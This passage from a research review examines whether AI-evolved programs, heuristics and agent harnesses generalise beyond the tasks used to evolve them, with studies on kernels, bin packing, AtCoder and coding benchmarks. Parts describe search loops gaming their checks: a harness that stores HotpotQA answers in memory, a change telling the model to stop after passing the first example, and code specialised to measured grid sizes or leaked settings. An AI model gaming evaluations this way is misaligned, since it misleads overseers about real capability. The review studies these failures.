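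Gemini's program for the lookup proof contained separate code for two number systems. Every measured setting used the first. The code for the second relied on a constant of about nine billion that was off by five, but the search never ran that code, so the error went undetected. GPT-5.5's program for the same task had the correct constant and was 46 times as fast as the starting program on the measured settings and 27 times as fast on the new setting.

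The bucket task adds many points on a curve into separate running totals, or buckets. The data used in the original measurements spread the points evenly, but in the new data one bucket received about 38% of them. Gemini's program assigned each bucket to one worker, which added its points one after another. This is fast when each worker has about one point at a time, but with uneven data the other workers wait for the one with the crowded bucket. The code assumes that the points are spread evenly, but it does not test for a particular setting.

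The wave simulation is a harmless case of a speedup that did not carry over to a new input. Opus 4.7 sped up the simulation mainly on the smallest grid. On the new grid, the starting program and the winning program both ran at 97% of the hardware's limit, so no program could have run much faster.

Reading the code would not have exposed every failure. On a multiplication task, Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared routine to use a table of 16 entries, without adding a branch. The measured settings needed 3 copies of the routine per thread, which fitted into the GPU's fast registers, and the program ran 2.1 times as fast as the starting program. The new setting needed 15 copies, which overflowed the registers, and the program ran at about a third of the starting program's speed. Its answers were still correct, so a test that checked only correctness would have passed the program.

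Some of the new settings are further from the measured ones than others, so the 16 failures include both overfitting to the measured items and failure under distribution shift. In a simulation of magnetism, GPT-5.5's winning program had special code for the three measured grid sizes, which were 256, 1,024 and 2,048 cells wide. It was 9% faster than the starting program on those grids and 12% slower on a grid 1,536 cells wide. This looks like overfitting to the items, because 1,536 is well within the measured range. The bucket task involved a distribution shift, from even to very uneven data, and the program had specialized to the even data.

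#### The speed-ups that carried over

Four of the 37 successes used a branch written for the new setting, which the task description had disclosed by mistake. That leaves 33 successes out of 53, or 62%, without this help. Opus 4.7's program for one elliptic-curve task reads the curve's parameters when it runs and treats every curve the same way. It was 2.70 times as fast as the starting program on the measured curve and 2.71 times as fast on a different one. Among the 19 cryptographic programs that carried over without a disclosed setting, 9 had a larger speed-up on the new setting than on the measured ones.

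The 5% threshold also lets some large losses count as successes. On the bucket task, Opus 4.7's program used a different method from Gemini's but also assumed evenly spread points. Its speed-up fell from 8.36 times to 1.18 times, just enough to pass.

The counts by cause are less certain than the speeds. Claude Fable 5 assigned the causes and had to cite specific code or measurements for each. A second AI grader, working without the first one's answers, chose the same category in 15 of 21 cases and agreed in 18 of 21 on whether the program had a real fault or was harmless. Most disagreements were over borderline cases, such as whether a 3% to 6% slowdown was noise.

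Gallego ran each task only once per model, all on one type of chip, but repeated three of the Opus 4.7 searches. The first repeat again produced a program that carried over well, and the second found no speed-up. The third, the sumcheck search, again produced a winner that ran at 0.89 times the starting speed on the new setting. This time the program had no branch for d = 2, and the model had instead optimized multiplication for only one of the two number systems, so the particular shortcut was partly chance.

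### Contest programs on private tests

Programming contests come closer to testing on fresh tasks from the same source. AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, runs contests in which programs search for good solutions to problems too hard to solve exactly. As on Kaggle, the result depends on private test cases, not the public ones. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) collected 121 search runs in a dataset called EvoTrace. Part of it covers ten AtCoder problems and four search frameworks: EvoX, GEPA, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Each run had 100 rounds.

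Pelleriti and colleagues used the private tests to rescore the programs that had successively held the best public score. The table gives the change in AtCoder rating points from the starting program to the final one, on the five problems with the largest changes. A dash marks a missing result.

| Problem | EvoX | GEPA | OpenEvolve | ShinkaEvolve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ahc015 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2,194 |
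| ahc024 | 0 | – | +1,606 | −1,610 |
| ahc026 | 0 | 0 | +1,735 | +10 |
| ahc027 | −45 | −489 | −69 | +30 |
| ahc046 | 0 | 0 | −1,995 | 0 |

On ahc024, OpenEvolve gained about 1,600 points and ShinkaEvolve lost about as many, although both had improved their public scores. That is roughly the difference between a beginner and a strong contestant. A rise in the public score therefore did not indicate which program would lose points.

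Such reversals were uncommon. Of 30 scored combinations of framework and problem, 9 improved on the private tests, 12 did not change and 9 got worse. Six of the nine losses were under 70 points, and two were only 1 and 3 points, which could easily be noise. Pelleriti and colleagues say that two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, but by their own counts three did: EvoX (3 of 8), OpenEvolve (3 of 9) and ShinkaEvolve (2 of 6). These percentages are a poor basis for ranking the frameworks, because each framework had so few problems and trivial losses are included. Pelleriti and colleagues found that the choice of problem predicted overfitting better than the choice of framework did.

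They also used a language model to label every edit the searches made, and its labels agreed well with a person's on a sample of 200. The most common kind of edit was adjusting a numerical constant. Edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm were rarer but more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines that a typical run added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier. One run repeatedly removed and restored the same cooling rate for a randomized search.

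Much of the late progress on the dataset's mathematical problems also came from tuning. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of a run and tuned their constants automatically, using only 24 evaluations per program. This raised the scores of 22 of the 36 programs. The tuned program matched or beat the run's final best score in 13 of the 15 cases where they compared the two. On one geometry problem, 100 rounds of evolution reached a score of 0.521, while tuning an intermediate program reached 0.886.

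This comparison measures how much the search itself contributed, as the random baselines do for neural networks. It provides little evidence about overfitting, because on a problem such as packing circles into a square, a better score means a better answer, and that answer isn't then applied to another task. On the contest problems, however, a constant tuned to the public cases may be wrong for the private ones.

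The final program is also only one of many that the same search could have produced. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 points where a run had set a new best score and gave a language model the same prompt ten times at each. The model almost never wrote the original program again, and its new programs typically reached about three quarters of the original score. As with Gallego's repeated searches, inspecting one winning program explains that program's behavior but may not reveal which faults the next run will have.

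### Bin-packing rules

Bin packing provides the best-studied case of an evolved rule that works on one distribution and fails on others. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a rule must put each into a bin before the next arrives, using as few bins as possible. A simple rule called best-fit chooses the fullest bin with room for the item. Another, first-fit, chooses the earliest-opened bin with room.

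FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system published in *Nature*, had a language model write and revise a short function that scores every bin for each new item, which then goes into the bin with the highest score. FunSearch evolved one function on bins of capacity 150 with item sizes spread evenly between 20 and 100. It evolved another on bins of capacity 100 with sizes from a Weibull distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with most items between about 20 and 70. A later system, EoH (Evolution of Heuristics), evolved plain-language descriptions along with the code and used the same five Weibull instances as FunSearch.

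These rules work very well on new instances from the original distributions. In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) measured the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum, so lower is better.

| Rule | Even sizes, smallest set | Even sizes, largest set | Weibull, 1,000 items | Weibull, 10,000 items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-fit | 5.81 | 4.94 | 4.63 | 4.00 |
| FunSearch rule for even sizes | 5.30 | 2.47 | – | – |
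| FunSearch rule for Weibull sizes | – | – | 3.66 | 0.37 |
| EoH rule | – | – | 2.18 | 0.56 |

The rules had therefore not merely overfitted to their training instances. Sim and colleagues then ran five evolved rules and five traditional ones on 6,064 instances from 12 other datasets, with bin capacities from 50 to 1.5 million. Best-fit, a traditional rule, came first overall and was the best or joint best on 10 of the 12 datasets. On average, it used 5.85% more bins than the minimum, while FunSearch's Weibull rule used 113% more and came last on every dataset.

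One of those datasets also had Weibull sizes but with different parameters, and that change was enough to turn this rule from one of the best into the worst. But a fifth rule, which the EoH researchers had evolved as code alone on Weibull data, did best on that dataset. FunSearch's rule for even sizes came second overall, so an evolved rule can also do reasonably well outside its original distribution.

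#### What the rules do

Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out why. FunSearch's rule for even sizes is a list of if-then statements, several of which never affect the result. In practice it does this:

1. If the item would leave 7 units or less in some bin, put it in the tightest such bin.
2. Otherwise, put it in the first bin where it would leave more than 21 units.
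3. Never leave a gap between those sizes, even if that means opening a new bin.

No item in the original distribution is smaller than 20, so a gap of 7 to 19 units would stay empty. The rule keeps a larger space open for a later item that fills it better. This works only if many items are still to come and few of them are small. Herrmann and Pallez found that best-fit is better with fewer than about 90 items, even on the original distribution.

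This probably also explains why the rule came second in Sim and colleagues' comparison. Nine of their 12 datasets have bins of capacity 1,000 or more, where a gap of 21 units hardly matters. On those datasets the rule behaves almost like first-fit, a sound general method.

The Weibull rule was much harder to understand from its code. Its formula combines powers of the item size and the remaining space, then subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score. Herrmann and Pallez could explain the rule only by running it and comparing its choices with those of simpler rules. It roughly follows the same principle, using a perfect fit if one exists and otherwise avoiding gaps of less than about 20 units, although the number 20 appears nowhere in the code. Its unusual dependence on neighboring bins gave no clear sign of where it would fail.

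Herrmann and Pallez then wrote the principle as a simple rule with two adjustable thresholds, one for a tight enough fit and one for the smallest gap worth keeping open. Tuned to each distribution, it used 0.7% fewer bins than FunSearch's rule for evenly distributed sizes and about 0.1% fewer than the two Weibull rules. It also worked on other distributions with few small items after they reset the thresholds, which took minutes on a laptop. The Weibull margins are too small to matter much, and with fixed thresholds this rule is as specialized as the evolved ones, but a person can see how to adjust it for new item sizes.

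Their result also weakens an argument by Sim and colleagues, who retuned the constants in four evolved rules, found little change across the 12 datasets, and concluded that no amount of tuning would help. But Sim and colleagues had tuned on instances from each rule's original distribution, so there was little reason to expect improvement elsewhere. Herrmann and Pallez tuned their simpler rule for the new distribution, and this was enough to improve its results there.

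The original comparison with best-fit also favored the evolved rules, because they were evolved on examples from the test distribution, while best-fit uses no information about which sizes are likely. Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier work on packing items from these distributions, so there was no known specialized rule for comparison. They acknowledge, though, that knowing a better rule was possible probably helped them find theirs.

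### A scheduling rule in daily use

AlphaEvolve, a program-search system that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, evolved a rule for a practical version of bin packing. Google's data centers must assign computing jobs to machines, and each job needs both processor capacity and memory. If a machine runs out of one, the rest of the other goes to waste. For each machine, let c be the share of its free processor capacity that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The evolved rule's score is

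−(c + m + c/m + m/c)

and machines with higher scores are preferable. The last two terms are least harmful when c and m are equal, so the rule favors machines where the job would use up both resources at the same rate. Unlike the bin-packing rules, it contains no thresholds or constants that depend on particular job sizes.

The search scored candidate rules in a simulator that replayed past workloads from across Google's data centers. The developers then tested the winner on more recent workloads that the search had not used. The winner beat the rule already in use, and Google deployed it across all its data centers. Measurements after deployment matched the simulator's results. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity that would otherwise go to waste.

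This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score because the final measurement was made on the work the rule was meant to do. Testing on recent workloads also checked the rule against gradual changes in the jobs, which a random split of old data would have missed. Google didn't need a rule that suited every data center, so specialization to its own workloads was no disadvantage. A company with a different mix of jobs and machines would have to repeat the test on its own records before relying on the rule.

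## Evolved agents on unseen tasks from the same benchmark

Evolved agents sometimes keep their whole gain on unseen tasks from the same benchmark and sometimes lose all of it. Losing it suggests that the agent overfit to the tasks used to evolve it. The overall gains on unseen tasks reported below range from −2 to 36 points. The largest lasting gains came from fixing a serious general fault in the starting harness.

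### A split of Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that an agent must complete at the command line. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang and colleagues divided them into 45 search tasks, 10 validation tasks and 34 held-out tasks. They used Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), an existing method in which one agent works out why earlier attempts failed and another edits the harness. The starting harness gave the model only a tool for running shell commands. AHE normally also looks for harnesses that other people have tuned for the benchmark, but they switched this off so that any gain had to come from the search.

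For each of three backbone models, the search ran on 45 tasks, and the harness that did best on 10 validation tasks was then tested on the other 34.

| Backbone model | Starting harness (%) | Evolved harness (%) | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3 | 64.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 72.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4 | 53.0 | −1.4 |
| Average | 63.2 | 63.2 | 0.0 |

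Each figure averages two runs, 68 attempts in total, so one attempt changes a figure by about 1.5 points. The gain on Opus and the loss on GPT-5.4 mini each equal about one attempt.

Wang and colleagues conclude that harness evolution appears prone to severe overfitting. Their result better supports the weaker claim that evolution did not help here, because the search probably produced little gain on its own tasks that could be lost on unseen ones. When they ran the search on all 89 tasks and tested the winner on the same tasks, the average success rate rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. Measurement noise could produce a difference that small, since the starting harness scored 59.4% with GPT-5.4 mini in one of their experiments and 56.9% in another.

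The search was also short. Wang and colleagues allowed five rounds, including one for the starting harness, leaving four for revisions. Ten validation tasks are too few to choose reliably among the harnesses. With one attempt per task, the score of a harness that succeeds 63% of the time has a standard deviation of about 15 points, so the researchers could easily have passed over a better one.

### What a 34-task test can miss

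Suppose two equally good harnesses get different results on a fifth of all tasks. If both make two attempts at each of 34 tasks, the measured difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 5 to 8 percentage points. It is about 5 if the disagreements vary randomly between attempts, and about 8 if each harness consistently solves tasks that the other fails. Averaging over three models lowers the standard deviation to between 3 and 4.5 points, provided the errors are independent across models.

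An average gain of zero is therefore compatible with a true gain of up to 6 to 9 points. If the true gain were 5 points, a test of this size would detect it at the 5% significance level only 20% to 36% of the time. With a single model, the true gain would have to be 15 to 22 points for an 80% chance of detection. These figures account for random variation in the tasks and attempts, but not in the search, which might have found a better or worse harness if run again.

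### Repeated attempts at the same cost

Wang and colleagues also asked whether evolution does better than simply trying again. They gave each method five attempts per task on all 89 tasks:

- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts with the starting harness.
- Sequential refinement lets each attempt build on a summary of the previous one.
- Harness evolution uses the attempts to improve one harness for all tasks.
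- Harness scaling rewrites the harness separately for each task.

They ran the comparison with and without access to each task's unit tests. Without the tests, the model in parallel sampling chooses the best of its own five answers, but with them, parallel sampling returns any answer that passes. The table gives averages over the three models.

| Method | Success without tests (%) | Success with tests (%) | At least one of five attempts passes (%) |
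| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt, starting harness | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Parallel sampling beat harness evolution in every column. The last column is the fairest comparison when tests are available, because every method gets credit for any successful attempt. In that column, five attempts with successive evolved harnesses solved slightly fewer tasks than five with the original harness. Without tests, evolution lowered GPT-5.4's success rate from 75.3% to 69.7%.

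Evolving a harness may still be worth the money, because an evolved harness can be reused after a single search, whereas parallel sampling needs five attempts at every future task. Real work also rarely comes with hidden tests to identify which attempt is right. But the comparison undermines scores from studies that report results on the same tasks they used for the search. If five attempts with the old harness would have scored higher, such a score is poor evidence of a better design.

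### Memorizing 20 questions

Gao and colleagues' acceptance rule accounts for reused tasks, but they also ran a stress test without it to see how badly a harness could overfit. They used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The score, Joint F1, depends on both the answer and the sentences cited to support it. In each round, the loop made one change to the harness's memory or how it selects evidence, and kept the change if the score rose on a fixed set of 20 questions. The proposer also based its changes on those questions.

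Averaged over five runs, the gain on the 20 questions (G_S) reached 24.4 points. The gain on 100 test questions (G_P) peaked at 5.1 points after one round and fell to −2.2 by round ten. The 26.6-point difference between G_S and the final G_P is due to overfitting to the items.

In one accepted change, for example, the proposer responded to a wrong answer about a Lady Gaga remix album by storing the question in memory with the correct answer and supporting sentences. The next time the question came up, the harness supplied the stored answer, and the question's score rose from 0 to 1.

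The harness retrieved memories by matching words, with a very low threshold. It retrieved the Lady Gaga memory for a test question about a South Korean boy group because both contained the word "album". Retrieving a memory also limited how many evidence paragraphs the model received, which cut out the article about the group's founding. The model still named the right company but cited the wrong sentence, so its score fell from 1 to 0. Across the test set, this one change lowered the average from 54.55% to 48.00%; 13 questions got worse and none improved. Memorizing an answer would have been harmless on new questions if retrieving it had not limited the evidence.

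The loop can also accept a harmful change without memorization. In another of Gao and colleagues' experiments, it checked each change on 40 problems drawn from a pool of 200 in APPS, a set of programming problems. One change told the model to stop once its program would pass the first example in the problem statement. Four of the 40 scores rose and two fell, for an average gain of 4 points, so the loop kept the change. With the change, the average on 300 test problems fell from 75.1% to 67.0%. One of those problems asked for the possible number of days off in a Martian year. Its first example contained only whole weeks, and the model's new program ignored any leftover days when calculating the maximum.

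### Gains that lasted on unseen tasks

*DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) evolved the harness of Monet, a Salesforce agent, on 94 tasks from TerminalWorld, another command-line benchmark, then tested it on 41 other TerminalWorld tasks. DarwinX keeps a population of harnesses and can merge those that solve different tasks. A new harness can become a parent only if it solves more tasks overall than its own parent and its losses on individual tasks stay within a set limit.

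With Claude Opus 4.8, the final merged harness solved 28 of the 41 unseen tasks, compared with 25 for the starting harness and 27 for Claude Code, the best existing agent in the comparison. Zhang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.45 for the three-task gain, which implies that the merged harness solved five tasks that the starting harness failed and failed two that the starting harness solved. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about −5 to +20 percentage points. With GPT-5.5, the merged harness solved 23 tasks and the starting harness solved 20, but three of the starting harness's failures were infrastructure errors that Zhang and colleagues did not rerun, and these could account for the entire gain.

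During the search, scores on the subset of tasks used for screening rose from 50.5% to 100%. G_S can't be calculated from these scores because the subset changed as the search went on, but they were a poor guide to performance on unseen tasks. Four high-scoring harnesses from the population solved 24, 25, 26 and 27 of the 41 unseen tasks, barely more on average than the starting harness. Zhang and colleagues take the merged harness's score of 28 as evidence for keeping a population, but this is very weak evidence, since it is only one task more than the best of those four.

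*The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence of a lasting gain. Its method, population-centered evolution (PCE), also keeps every harness it has tested. To improve one, it picks a task and tallies how all the harnesses did on it. An agent then compares their logs and writes a short note on why some failed, and a second agent uses the note to edit the chosen harness. The rival method, Group-Evolving Agents (GEA), started from the same harness and used the same models, but it showed the editing agent records from only two selected parents.

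Yan and colleagues ran both methods for ten generations on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and, separately, on 60 from Polyglot, a set of coding tasks in six languages. They tested each method's winning agent on three sets of unseen tasks and reran it on the tasks used in the search.

| Tasks | Start (%) | GEA (%) | PCE (%) | PCE's gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench, 60 search tasks | 56.7 | 66.3 | 70.3 | +13.6 |
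| SWE-bench, 60 unseen tasks | 53.3 | 65.3 | 70.3 | +17.0 |
| SWE-bench, 140 unseen tasks | 50.0 | 70.0 | 72.9 | +22.9 |
| Polyglot, 60 search tasks | 72.3 | 92.0 | 96.0 | +23.7 |
| Polyglot, 165 unseen tasks | 62.4 | 90.3 | 97.0 | +34.6 |

Both methods gained more on the unseen tasks than on the search tasks, so there is no sign of overfitting to the search tasks themselves. The 140-task set is easy in one respect, because 118 of its tasks come from the Django project, which also supplied 35 of the 60 search tasks. But the set of 60 unseen tasks spans 12 projects, and PCE gained 17 points there.

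PCE's SWE-bench winner scored 75.0% during the search and 70.3% on the 60 unseen tasks. Yan and colleagues reran the winners on the search tasks, where this harness also scored 70.3%. The drop therefore came from selecting a harness whose original score was high by luck, not from overfitting to the search tasks.

PCE beat GEA on all three unseen sets. On the 140 SWE-bench tasks, it solved 102 to GEA's 98, a gap that could easily be chance. On the 165 Polyglot tasks, it solved 160 to GEA's 149. Even if the two agents never failed on the same task, chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. Yan and colleagues tested only one winning agent per method on each benchmark's unseen tasks, so this is a comparison of particular agents more than of methods. On the search tasks, every PCE run had a higher best score than any GEA run, with two runs of each method on SWE-bench and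 three on Polyglot.

Borthwick (2026), in *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution*, tracked held-out scores throughout the search. The system, RoboPhD, evolves complete Python agents to meet a chosen cost per task. The agents can call any of nine language models, so evolution can change the backbone model as well as the code. The search used 100 problems from DS-1000, a data-science coding benchmark, and 66 queries from PaperFindingBench, which tests literature search. The held-out sets had 900 and 267 tasks, respectively.

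Borthwick tested five agents from each of four runs, two per benchmark: the starting agent, the agent from iteration 2, the leaders after iterations 6 and 11, and the final winner. Both the held-out score and the cost per task rose at all 16 steps from one agent to the next. The starting agents had made only one or two calls to a single cheap model. Some of the gain must therefore come from extra computation and stronger models.

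Borthwick's test would also catch only severe overfitting, in which held-out scores fall while search scores rise. It would miss milder overfitting, in which both rise but search scores rise much faster. Ruling out this milder form requires comparing G_S with G_P.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Search tasks | Unseen tasks | Start on unseen tasks (%) | Gain on unseen tasks (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
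| Wang and colleagues, Terminal-Bench | 45 | 34 | 63.2 | 0.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, TerminalWorld, Opus 4.8 | 94 | 41 | 61.0 | +7.3 |
| Yan and colleagues, SWE-bench | 60 | 140 | 50.0 | +22.9 |
| Yan and colleagues, Polyglot | 60 | 165 | 62.4 | +34.6 |

Test size is enough to explain the different results on Terminal-Bench and TerminalWorld, since a true gain of about 5 points would fit both. But test size can't explain Yan and colleagues' gains, which are far larger than the 6 to 9 points that Wang and colleagues could have missed.

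**The number of search tasks** explains little of the variation in this table. Yan and colleagues had 15 more search tasks than Wang and colleagues, and fewer than Zhang and colleagues. Very small search sets are probably still risky when a harness can store answers, as Gao and colleagues' experiment with 20 questions suggests. Gao and colleagues' main experiments used a search pool of 200 items and a test set of 300. With the same rule of keeping anything that scored better, test scores rose by between 7.9 and 36.2 points. But those experiments also used different starting harnesses and allowed more kinds of edit, so the larger pool may not explain the gains.

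Wang and colleagues suggest that their agents gained nothing on unseen tasks because there was little room for improvement. In their view, agents already do well on Terminal-Bench and the remaining failures come from the model, since a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most solvable tasks. The starting scores alone don't support this. Their agents started at 63.2% on unseen tasks, while Yan and colleagues' agent started at 62.4% on Polyglot and gained almost 35 points. The models also hadn't reached their limit on Terminal-Bench. With the starting harness, they solved 82% of the tasks in at least one of five attempts, so a harness that made them more reliable could have raised the score.

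**The starting harness** is the explanation that best fits the results. Gains depend on whether it has faults that affect many tasks and that an edit can fix. On one of Yan and colleagues' SWE-bench tasks, 10 of 17 attempts by different harnesses ended with no code change submitted. The harness could finish without checking for a code change, so the search added a check and a limited number of repair attempts. A fix like that should help on any repair task, including unseen ones. GEA also gained 20 points on the 140 unseen tasks and 28 on Polyglot's 165, so most of the improvement did not depend on PCE's particular method.

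Gao and colleagues deliberately built such faults into their main experiments. Their starting harness for HotpotQA told the model to return the first article title it saw and ignore the rest. It scored about 33% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the stress test, the harness already scored 54.55% before the Lady Gaga change, so fewer easy repairs remained.

The backbone model may also contribute. Yan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning in theirs, while Wang and colleagues used high reasoning effort. A model that reasons at length may already do some of the checking that an evolved harness would add.

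**Feedback** seems to matter less, at least for overfitting. Access to unit tests changed the effect of evolution on Terminal-Bench only from −0.8 to +2.1 points. PCE's fuller evidence probably explains some of its 7-point lead over GEA on unseen Polyglot tasks, but GEA had gained 28 points without it. Showing the proposer correct answers does not always lead to memorization either. RoboPhD showed its proposer the answers, and its agents' held-out scores kept rising. RoboPhD scores agents on a new random batch of tasks in each iteration, and its instructions include three reminders that the goal is to do well on unseen problems. Either could have helped, but the four runs don't isolate their effects.

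Wang and colleagues found large gains from harness changes in long games, where feedback is detailed and agents start far from a perfect score. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, letting Claude Opus 4.8 revise its harness as it played raised its average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with the same number of actions. But the agent adapted its harness to each game and was scored on that same game, so the result does not show how well the adapted harnesses would work on unseen games.

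A longer search might have helped on Terminal-Bench, since four revisions is far fewer than the 20 new harnesses in each of Yan and colleagues' runs. But on Polyglot, GEA's main run had already raised the search score from about 43 of 60 tasks to 50 after four new harnesses. If Wang and colleagues' starting harness had contained an equally obvious fault, four revisions would probably have been enough to find it.

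### Scores that mix search and unseen tasks

Yan and colleagues' headline figures are 72.1% on 200 SWE-bench tasks and 96.7% on 225 Polyglot tasks. Both totals include the 60 search tasks. If a share w of the reported tasks were search tasks, then

headline gain = w·G_S + (1 − w)·G_P

For SWE-bench, w is 0.3. Mixing seen and unseen tasks does not inflate the evolved agent's result here. Its headline gain over the starting agent is 20.1 points, compared with 22.9 on the 140 unseen tasks alone.

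A headline gain calculated with the same formula can hide a loss on new questions. With search tasks making up 30% of the benchmark (w = 0.3), the harness in Gao and colleagues' stress test would show a headline gain of 0.3 × 24.4 + 0.7 × (−2.2), or about 5.8 points, despite scoring 2.2 points lower on new questions. A larger share of search tasks would make the headline gain larger.

Averaging across benchmarks causes a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues say that DarwinX adds about 17 points on average over four benchmarks. It gained 7.7 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the search used all 89 tasks in the reported evaluation. It gained 49.5 and 3.4 points on two tests under distribution shift, and the 49.5 alone contributes more than 12 of the 17 points. Only the fourth gain, 7.3 points on TerminalWorld, measures performance on unseen tasks from the same source, and it amounts to three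 more tasks solved out of 41.

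## Evolved agents on other benchmarks, harder tasks and other models

An evolved agent sometimes keeps almost all of its gain on another benchmark, but sometimes the gain disappears or becomes a loss. Edits that fix a general fault in the starting harness transfer best. Switching to a new backbone model can reduce the gain as much as switching to new tasks, and some experiments change both at once.

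### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the DGM, a coding agent that edits its own harness. The starting agent has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favoring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent reads the logs of its own attempts, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code.

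They evolved one agent on SWE-bench Verified and another on Polyglot, then tested each on the other benchmark.

| Evolved on | Tested on | Start (%) | Evolved (%) | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | 20.0 | 50.0 | +30.0 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 | +4.5 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | 14.2 | 30.7 | +16.5 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 | +14.7 |

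On Polyglot, the agent evolved on SWE-bench achieved 89% of the gain that came from searching on Polyglot itself. On SWE-bench, the agent evolved on Polyglot achieved only 15% of the gain that came from searching on SWE-bench. Its gain was 4.5 points, or nine tasks out of 200, which could be chance.

The comparison overstates the benefit of searching on Polyglot, because the 30.7% score covers the whole benchmark, including the tasks that guided the search. On a 50-task subset used in the search, the score had risen from 14% to 38%. If the agent did equally well on those tasks in the full test, it gained about 14 points on the other 175, roughly what the agent evolved on SWE-bench gained without any search on Polyglot.

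Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements reflect general skill rather than overfitting. The SWE-bench agent's new features make this plausible. It can view part of a file by line number, edit by replacing a piece of text, and make several attempts at a task before a model picks the best. These should help with most coding tasks, although making several attempts also uses more computation, which the comparison does not hold constant. In a further test, an agent evolved only on Polyglot's Python tasks did about as well in other languages as one evolved on all of them.

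### When the model changes too

These swaps changed the backbone model as well as the benchmark. Agents in the SWE-bench search were tested with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and those in the Polyglot search with o3-mini. The starting scores in the table show that each transferred agent ran with the model normally used on its new benchmark. Zhang and colleagues also ran each agent on its original benchmark with other models, which helps separate the effects of the two changes.

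| Benchmark (search and test) | Model | Start (%) | Evolved (%) | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (search model) | 20.0 | 50.0 | +30.0 |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 | +40.5 |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 | +10.0 |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (search model) | 14.2 | 30.7 | +16.5 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 | +1.3 |
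| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 | +1.2 |

With o3-mini, the SWE-bench agent gained 10.0 points on SWE-bench and 14.7 on Polyglot, so its gain did not shrink on the other benchmark when the model stayed the same. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Polyglot agent gained only 1.3 points on Polyglot itself, so it had almost no gain to lose on SWE-bench with that model. The apparent specialization to a benchmark may therefore be mostly specialization to a model. This reading is tentative because it rests on one agent per benchmark and a point on SWE-bench is not equivalent to a point on Polyglot.

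The SWE-bench results show improvements generalizing across models. Zhang and colleagues say the Polyglot results do too, but there the Claude models each solved only about three more tasks out of 225. With the starting harness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet already scored higher than o3-mini did with the evolved one. The search may mainly have fixed problems that o3-mini had and the Claude models did not.

An evolved harness can also add fewer points when it runs on a weaker model. Xia and colleagues evolved a harness with Gemini 3.5 Flash that raised that model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 14.1 points. The same harness raised the score of the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite by only 3.4 points, or three tasks. But the smaller model started with only 11.2% of the tasks solved, so its gain was larger as a share of its starting score (30% against 22%).

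### HyperAgents outside coding

The DGM uses a fixed procedure, written for coding, to choose what each agent should improve. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a successor, HyperAgents, in *Hyperagents*. It combines the agent that does the tasks and the agent that edits it into one program, and the search can change any part of that program. The researchers ran HyperAgents five times on two tasks at once: predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot.

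On unseen papers, median accuracy rose from 0% to 71%. The starting agent scored zero because it failed to give its answers in the required format. Flipping a coin would have scored about 50%, and an existing human-designed reviewer scored 63%, so the improvement in judgement is much smaller than 71 points.

The robot experiment changes the task between search and test. During the search, the agent wrote rewards for walking forward. In the test, it had to write a reward for raising the robot's torso as high as possible. This is best done by jumping, which a reward for walking does not teach. The median score rose from 0.060 for the starting agent to 0.372 for the evolved agents, slightly above the 0.348 from simply rewarding torso height. Much of this gain probably came from learning how to use the simulator, since the starting agent's code often failed to run. The evolved agents had collected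 notes on valid variable names and sensible reward sizes, which apply equally to walking and jumping.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the evolved programs on a third task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The transferred agents scored 0.0, the same as the starting agent, so their improvement at doing tasks had not carried over. The part of the program that improves agents did much better when the researchers held it fixed and let it produce new grading agents for 50 rounds.

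| What they transferred | Median grading accuracy gained after 50 rounds |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| Task-doing part only | 0.10 |
| Improving part only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

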